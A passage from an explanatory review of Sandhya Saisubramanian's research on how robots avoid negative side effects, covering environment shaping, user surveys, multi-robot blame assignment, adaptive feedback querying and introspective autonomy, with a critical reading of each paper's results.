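Shaping did much better than learning from feedback in both tasks, but the test conditions put feedback at a disadvantage. The agent's state didn't include the rug, vase or pothole, so it had no good way to generalize from the feedback it got. In box pushing it also had no slack. The agent ignored all feedback if following it would have violated the slack, so it could avoid the rug only if another route was equally short. Saisubramanian and colleagues name both causes. The experiments show that shaping works where feedback is expected to fail, but not which method is better for an agent that can detect the rug and is allowed a short detour. In the first half of the same paper, the researchers found that feedback works well in that situation.

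### What users said

Shaping is useful only if people are willing to do it. Saisubramanian, Shannon Roberts and Zilberstein studied this willingness using a questionnaire in *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* (2021). The study's main findings on tolerance support Saisubramanian's interest in everyday harms. It appeared in the late-breaking work track at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, according to Oregon State University's *Refereed Conferences/ Journals/ Workshop/ Technical Magazine Articles*.

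The researchers recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to fill in a preliminary questionnaire. They then invited 300 of these people to take the surveys on the vacuum cleaner and the self-driving car. The vacuum cleaner sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The car drove fast through potholes, which made the ride bumpy, and braked harshly at stop signs.

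Respondents rated their tolerance of the side effects and their trust in the system as low, medium or high. They also said whether they would help to reduce the side effects and whether they would accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route, to avoid them.

Tolerance varied between people and depended on how severe the side effect was. On the third question, Saisubramanian reported that users were willing to help, including by marking areas where the system could operate safely, rearranging the environment and giving feedback, which she described as the simplest option. Respondents were also generally willing to accept worse performance, more so for the car than for the vacuum cleaner. She attributed the difference to familiarity, because human drivers also take longer routes to avoid bumpy roads.

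The answer about longer routes supports the use of slack, since it suggests that people don't insist on the fastest performance. The answers on trust are harder to interpret because the medium-trust option meant that a respondent's trust would suffer if the system did not adapt over time. Respondents with moderate trust for other reasons had no better option, so the study probably overstates how much people care about adaptation.

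The survey finding that matters most for shaping is people's willingness to rearrange a room, which the journal paper cites as support. It shows that people do not reject the idea outright. But respondents only had to say they would help. They did not have to watch a robot make several runs, work out what it would do next and then move the furniture. People who would lay down a sheet once might not do so every week. The survey is also little guide to what would happen on roads, where a passenger can neither fill a pothole nor lower a speed limit. A better test would give people a robot that causes a minor nuisance and count how many of them have changed anything in their surroundings a month later.

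### Who does the work

Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge how much the method requires of the person. Some changes require skill, but the method does not model what the person can do and assumes they can make every change on the list. It also assumes they can predict the agent's behavior from a few runs. Testing many changes takes time, and the agent has to compute a new plan for each one, which can be slow if its model is large.

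A change can also cause trouble later, because the method assumes that the agent keeps doing the same task. If the box robot also has to fetch laundry, a permanent barrier around the rug may block its way or lead to new side effects. Even a temporary barrier can get in the way of other machines doing different tasks in the same place. The method doesn't check for either problem. Saisubramanian and her coauthors hoped to build systems that switch between feedback and shaping depending on the agent, the side effect and the kind of help a person prefers. Her CAREER project returns to shaping.

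This work does not settle who ought to prevent the harm. The utility formula includes the cost to the person who makes the change and leaves out the manufacturer. That is reasonable for a single household, because the owner benefits from the robot, knows which rug matters and can protect it today without waiting for a new model. But if the same robot dirties rugs in 10,000 homes, every owner has to discover the problem and buy a protective sheet, while the manufacturer could add rugs to the robot's model once. The sheet may still be each owner's best choice under the formula, which compares only the changes the owner can make.

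## Several robots, several kinds of feedback and introspection, 2022 to 2026

The 2020 feedback method was for a single robot, which learned from one kind of feedback about the immediate harms of a single action. After moving to Oregon State University, Saisubramanian worked with students and former colleagues to remove these restrictions, mostly in separate papers.

### Harm from a sequence of actions

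A passenger may not mind if a car speeds through one puddle but may object if it does so all the way home. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) addresses such harms, which depend on what the system has already done. A finite-state controller moves between a fixed number of nodes as events occur, which gives it a rough memory of them. In the paper's box-pushing task, the harm is mild if the robot has dirtied up to 25 percent of the rug by the end and severe if more. A person labels whole runs by severity, an algorithm fits the controller to the labels, and the planner then treats the controller's current node as part of the state. With eight nodes and 75 training runs, the controller put 91 percent of new runs in the right category. The robot then avoided all side effects with a slack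 of 20 percent, but the planner found no solution at 15 percent. A person still has to specify which events the controller tracks, such as driving through a puddle near a pedestrian.

The same experiments confirm that dividing the slack among states causes trouble. On a tiny grid, wrapping the box in a protective sheet added 5 to the plan's cost, which the total slack of 5 allowed. But under the 2015 rule, the limit for each state was only 0.05, so the lexicographic planner dirtied the rug even with a perfect model of the harm. Srivastava and colleagues apply the slack to the whole plan, and their robot wraps the box. Saisubramanian's 2020 experiments had much better results with nominally the same planner, which makes it more likely that the 2020 code applied the slack generously.

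### Several robots

Robots can also jointly cause harm that none of them would cause alone. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor is harmless, but several at once block the way for workers. Each robot can plan its own task without considering the others, but the penalty depends on what all of them do.

One solution is for neighboring robots to coordinate. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of robots pushing boxes in adjacent areas, where certain floors make a loud noise if neighbors push at the same time. Each robot first discards the actions that would interfere too much with its own task. The robots then exchange messages to find the combination of remaining actions that does the least joint harm. In two simulated tasks, this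 worked better than learning without collaboration. However, someone has to specify which robots can cause harm together, and these groups must be small.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, object that this kind of coordination becomes intractable in large problems. Their method, RECON, divides the joint penalty among the robots so that each can plan alone:

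1. Each robot plans for its own task.
2. A central monitor calculates the penalty for what the robots do together.
3. If the penalty exceeds a threshold, the central system assigns each robot a share of the blame.
4. The robots plan again, with the task first and their share of the penalty second.

A robot's share depends on how far it could have lowered the penalty by itself. In the corridor, RECON compares the actual penalty with what it would have been if the robot had carried a small shelf instead of a large one, with everything else unchanged. The blame B for robot i in the joint state s is

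b_i(s) = ½ [R\* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′)]

B_i(s) = R(s) × b_i(s) / Σ b_j(s), summed over all robots j

R(s) is the current joint penalty, R\* is the largest possible one, and min R(s′) is the lowest penalty robot i could have achieved alone. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose the largest possible penalty is 10 and the current penalty is 8. Robot A could have lowered it to 2, while robot B could not have lowered it. Then b is ½ (10 + 6) = 8 for A and ½ (10 + 0) = 5 for B. A's share of the current penalty is 8 × 8/13, or about 4.9, and B's is 8 × 5/13, or about 3.1.

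So B gets more than a third of the blame for a harm it could not reduce. This is because of R\*, which Rustagi and Saisubramanian include to keep the blame from becoming negative. R\* also means that a robot that could have removed the entire penalty gets at most twice the blame of one that could have changed nothing. The researchers correctly write that robots already making their best efforts receive a smaller penalty than others, but B may still change its route for no benefit. The priority on B's task limits how much that change can hurt its performance on the task.

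They tested RECON in three simulated settings: underwater sampling near coral, a kitchen and a warehouse. It reduced the penalties more than the alternatives did, even though only the half of the robots with the most blame made new plans. With 100 robots, the calculation took four minutes for the underwater task but more than three hours for the kitchen.

The physical test used two TurtleBots, which are small wheeled robots, on an indoor map where they could not avoid every side effect. Without RECON, 40.3 percent of the states they encountered involved side effects. A version of RECON that also learns from the hypothetical cases reduced this to 10.3 percent. An older way of dividing blame reduced it only to 38.9 percent, and an adaptation of the method by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues increased it to 46.8 percent. RECON's reduction is large, but two robots on one map are a small test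 of a method designed for large groups of robots.

RECON also assumes that the central monitor already has the penalty, either supplied by a designer or learned from people. The method divides the penalty for a known harm among the robots, but it does not discover new harms. The assumption seems reasonable in a warehouse, where one company runs all the robots and workers can complain about a blocked corridor. It would be harder to meet on a public sidewalk with robots from several companies.

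### Choosing what to ask

A robot that has to learn the penalty from people should not waste their time. Saisubramanian's earlier comparison found that every feedback format has its own bias and that more informative formats often take more work. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) therefore lets the agent choose both what to ask about and how to ask. An expanded version with the same title, published in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* in February 2026, adds experiments with people.

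Besides approval, corrections and demonstrations, the agent can ask a person to choose the safer of two actions, or to say how severe a harm is. It repeats four steps:

1. It groups states with similar features, such as all those with a vase on a carpet.
2. It samples "critical" states to ask about. Every group supplies at least one, and groups where the agent's last predictions were most wrong supply more.
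3. It picks one format for the whole batch. A format scores higher if it has been informative so far and the person is likely to answer in it, and lower if it takes more effort. Formats that the agent has rarely used get a bonus.
4. It asks its questions and trains a random forest on all the answers so far.

The agent stops when it has used up its budget for questions or its predictions are close enough to the answers. It measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

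D = Σ p(l) log(p(l)/q(l)), summed over the labels "no harm", "mild" and "severe"

For a given state, p is the share of actions to which the person gives each label, and q is the share to which the agent does. If the person labels two of four actions severely harmful and the agent predicted only one, D is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.25), or about 0.14.

This measure compares only the totals. An agent gets a divergence of zero even if it expects harm from turning left when the harm comes from turning right. It then has no reason to ask more about that state and may stop too early. The 2024 version compared the labels action by action, which avoids this problem.

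In three simulated tasks, the agent's side effects were similar to or lower than those of agents that always used the easiest format, always used the format most likely to get an answer, or asked about random states. The 2024 paper also shows that a fixed sequence of formats would be hard to choose, because demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot pushed a box through hazard zones but after corrections when it had to get past vases.

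However, avoiding harm could raise the average cost of reaching the goal. In the 2024 results for street navigation, where some harm was unavoidable, that cost rose from 36 to 49. In the vase task it rose from 36 to 63, although an agent that knew all the penalties had a cost of only 54. Anand and Saisubramanian write that their method does not substantially affect task performance, which is hard to reconcile with the 75 percent increase in the vase task.

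The likely reason is that the agent adds the two objectives together instead of ranking them:

R(s, a) = θ₁ R_T(s, a) + θ₂ R_N(s, a)

R_T is the reward for the task, R_N is the learned penalty, and both weights were 1 in the experiments. One severe side effect therefore counts as much as ten steps, and there is no slack to limit the total length of the detours. Saisubramanian and her coauthors had rejected weighted sums in 2020 partly for this reason.

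### Thirty people and a robot arm

Twelve people first tried the method with a simulated agent in a grid world. They reported that the agent chose intelligent questions, asked about states that mattered and improved with their feedback. In the main study, 30 participants aged 18 to 72 gave feedback to a Kinova robot arm that delivered a plush toy and a rigid box to separate bins. Hitting a fragile object with the toy was a mild side effect, and hitting it with the box was a severe one. Participants answered some questions on a screen and others by moving the arm with their hands.

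Each participant first practiced every format and rated how likely they would be to answer in it and how much effort it took. They then trained the robot in four ways, including an existing method called reward inference, which picks a format based on how rationally the person seems to answer. The averages were:

| How the robot chose its questions | Side-effect penalty | Workload (1 to 7) | Competence (1 to 9) |
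| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive states and formats | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Reward inference | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Random states, adaptive formats | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |

The clearest result is that removing either choice roughly tripled the penalty. Participants also rated the full method as significantly more competent than the two reduced versions. The advantage over reward inference is much less certain, because the difference in penalty is about one standard error and the researchers report no significance test for it. They still conclude that the results confirm their hypothesis.

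They also conclude that adaptive questions reduce workload. But among the four conditions, workload differed significantly only between reward inference and the version that asked about random states. On a seven-point scale, participants gave the full method 3.14 for asking about the states they considered important and 3.79 for using the formats they preferred. The researchers interpret these ratings as showing that the questions matched people's preferences, although both are below the midpoint of 4.

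The method assumes that feedback is immediate and accurate, but feedback in one of its formats is not always accurate. When a person compares two safe actions, they have to pick one, and the agent records the other as severely harmful. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* names biased feedback as an open problem and proposes correcting for it in future work.

### Changing priorities and checking reasons

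Always putting the task first is too rigid for a robot that moves between different surroundings. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian let the ranking of objectives depend on context. Their warehouse robot prioritizes fast delivery in ordinary areas, avoiding damage on slippery tiles, and staying out of people's way in narrow corridors with workers.

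The planner computes a policy for each ranking and combines them, so that the robot follows the policy for its current location. The combined policy can trap the robot in a loop if one policy sends it into a corridor and the next sends it back out. The planner therefore checks whether the robot can reach the goal from every state. If it cannot, the planner revises the policies for less important contexts first and keeps the others fixed.

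When the researchers specified the contexts, the robot reached its goal in every simulated trial, compared with 83 to 95 percent of trials without the revisions. When it inferred the contexts from ten expert runs, it succeeded in more than 96 percent of trials in two tasks but only 63 percent in a taxi task. The researchers acknowledge that deciding which objective comes first in each context is partly an ethical question, which their algorithm leaves to people.

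A robot can also learn the right behavior for the wrong reason. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a car trained on data in which drivers always stop for people walking dogs. The car may learn to stop for a person with a dog but not for a dog alone, a case that never appears in the data. The paper's program shows how much each feature contributes to the learned reward. A person who sees that dogs count for little can reject this explanation and choose a better one. The program then searches for a reward function that fits the choice.

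In simulated tasks with simple reward functions, accuracy stopped improving after 128 training examples because further examples contained nothing new. Adding 64 comparisons of explanations raised accuracy to its maximum. But one type of explanation, which showed how strongly a feature counted but not whether it counted for or against stopping, lowered the average reward in the dog task from −4.2 without explanations to −15.6. Explanations cover only the features in the robot's model, so they cannot reveal that the model is missing a feature such as a rug.

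### Introspective autonomy

Saisubramanian's main goal is now an agent that can detect such gaps itself. In her research statement *Planning and Learning for Reliable Autonomy in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, 2023), she wrote that designers typically know when a system lacks information necessary for its task, but not when it lacks information that seems irrelevant to the task and whose absence leads to side effects. She said her group was developing systems aware of their own limitations and biases.

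The term for this in her five-year CAREER project is "introspective autonomy". According to Oregon State University's *Sandhya Saisubramanian receives NSF CAREER award*, published in June 2026, an introspective agent would assess whether it knows enough, rather than assume its model is correct, and work out what further information would improve its decisions. The project will also develop methods for planning with changing priorities, deciding when and how to seek information, and environment shaping. For example, if a person covers a rug, the robot should detect the change and plan a new route.

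These are plans, although some of the parts exist. Oregon State University lists a 2021 workshop paper by Minori Narita, Saisubramanian and colleagues on identifying features missing from a state representation. In 2022, Saisubramanian and others published a method in which a second process monitors the agent for safety violations and chooses how to recover. In March 2026, an ICLR workshop accepted a paper on learning transferable user preferences, according to Saisubramanian's laboratory, the IRAS research group. The group's crop-prediction work, which is not about side effects, is already available to 26,000 growers.

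The difficult part will be telling whether the robot lacks data or features. When predictions are wrong, the adaptive method has the robot ask more questions about similar states, which would not help a robot that cannot detect rugs. An introspective robot would have to infer from the contradictory answers that its model lacks a feature, and then identify that feature.

Saisubramanian also wants robots to learn from indirect signals in their surroundings, without repeatedly interrupting people. As a first step, the agent in the 2024 version of the adaptive method used recordings of where people looked while playing an Atari game. It treated an action as acceptable if its outcome matched the direction of the player's gaze. This assumption is risky outside a game because people also look at things that are going wrong, such as a vase about to fall.

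Human behavior can mislead a robot in other ways. Saisubramanian gives the example of a person who needs morning coffee to function better, a habit that a robot should not copy before each task. A robot also has to recognize that a road closure is only a temporary change to the map. Her group plans to test its methods with a wheeled Jackal robot among pedestrians and cyclists on campus, and with a Kinova arm that stacks blocks and wipes kitchen counters.

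Saisubramanian hopes that people who see an agent make a mistake will eventually be confident that it can "recognize why it happened and learn to overcome it." That is harder than what the robot had to do in the study with 30 participants. Its state representation already recorded each obstacle and whether it was fragile, so it only had to learn which collisions mattered.
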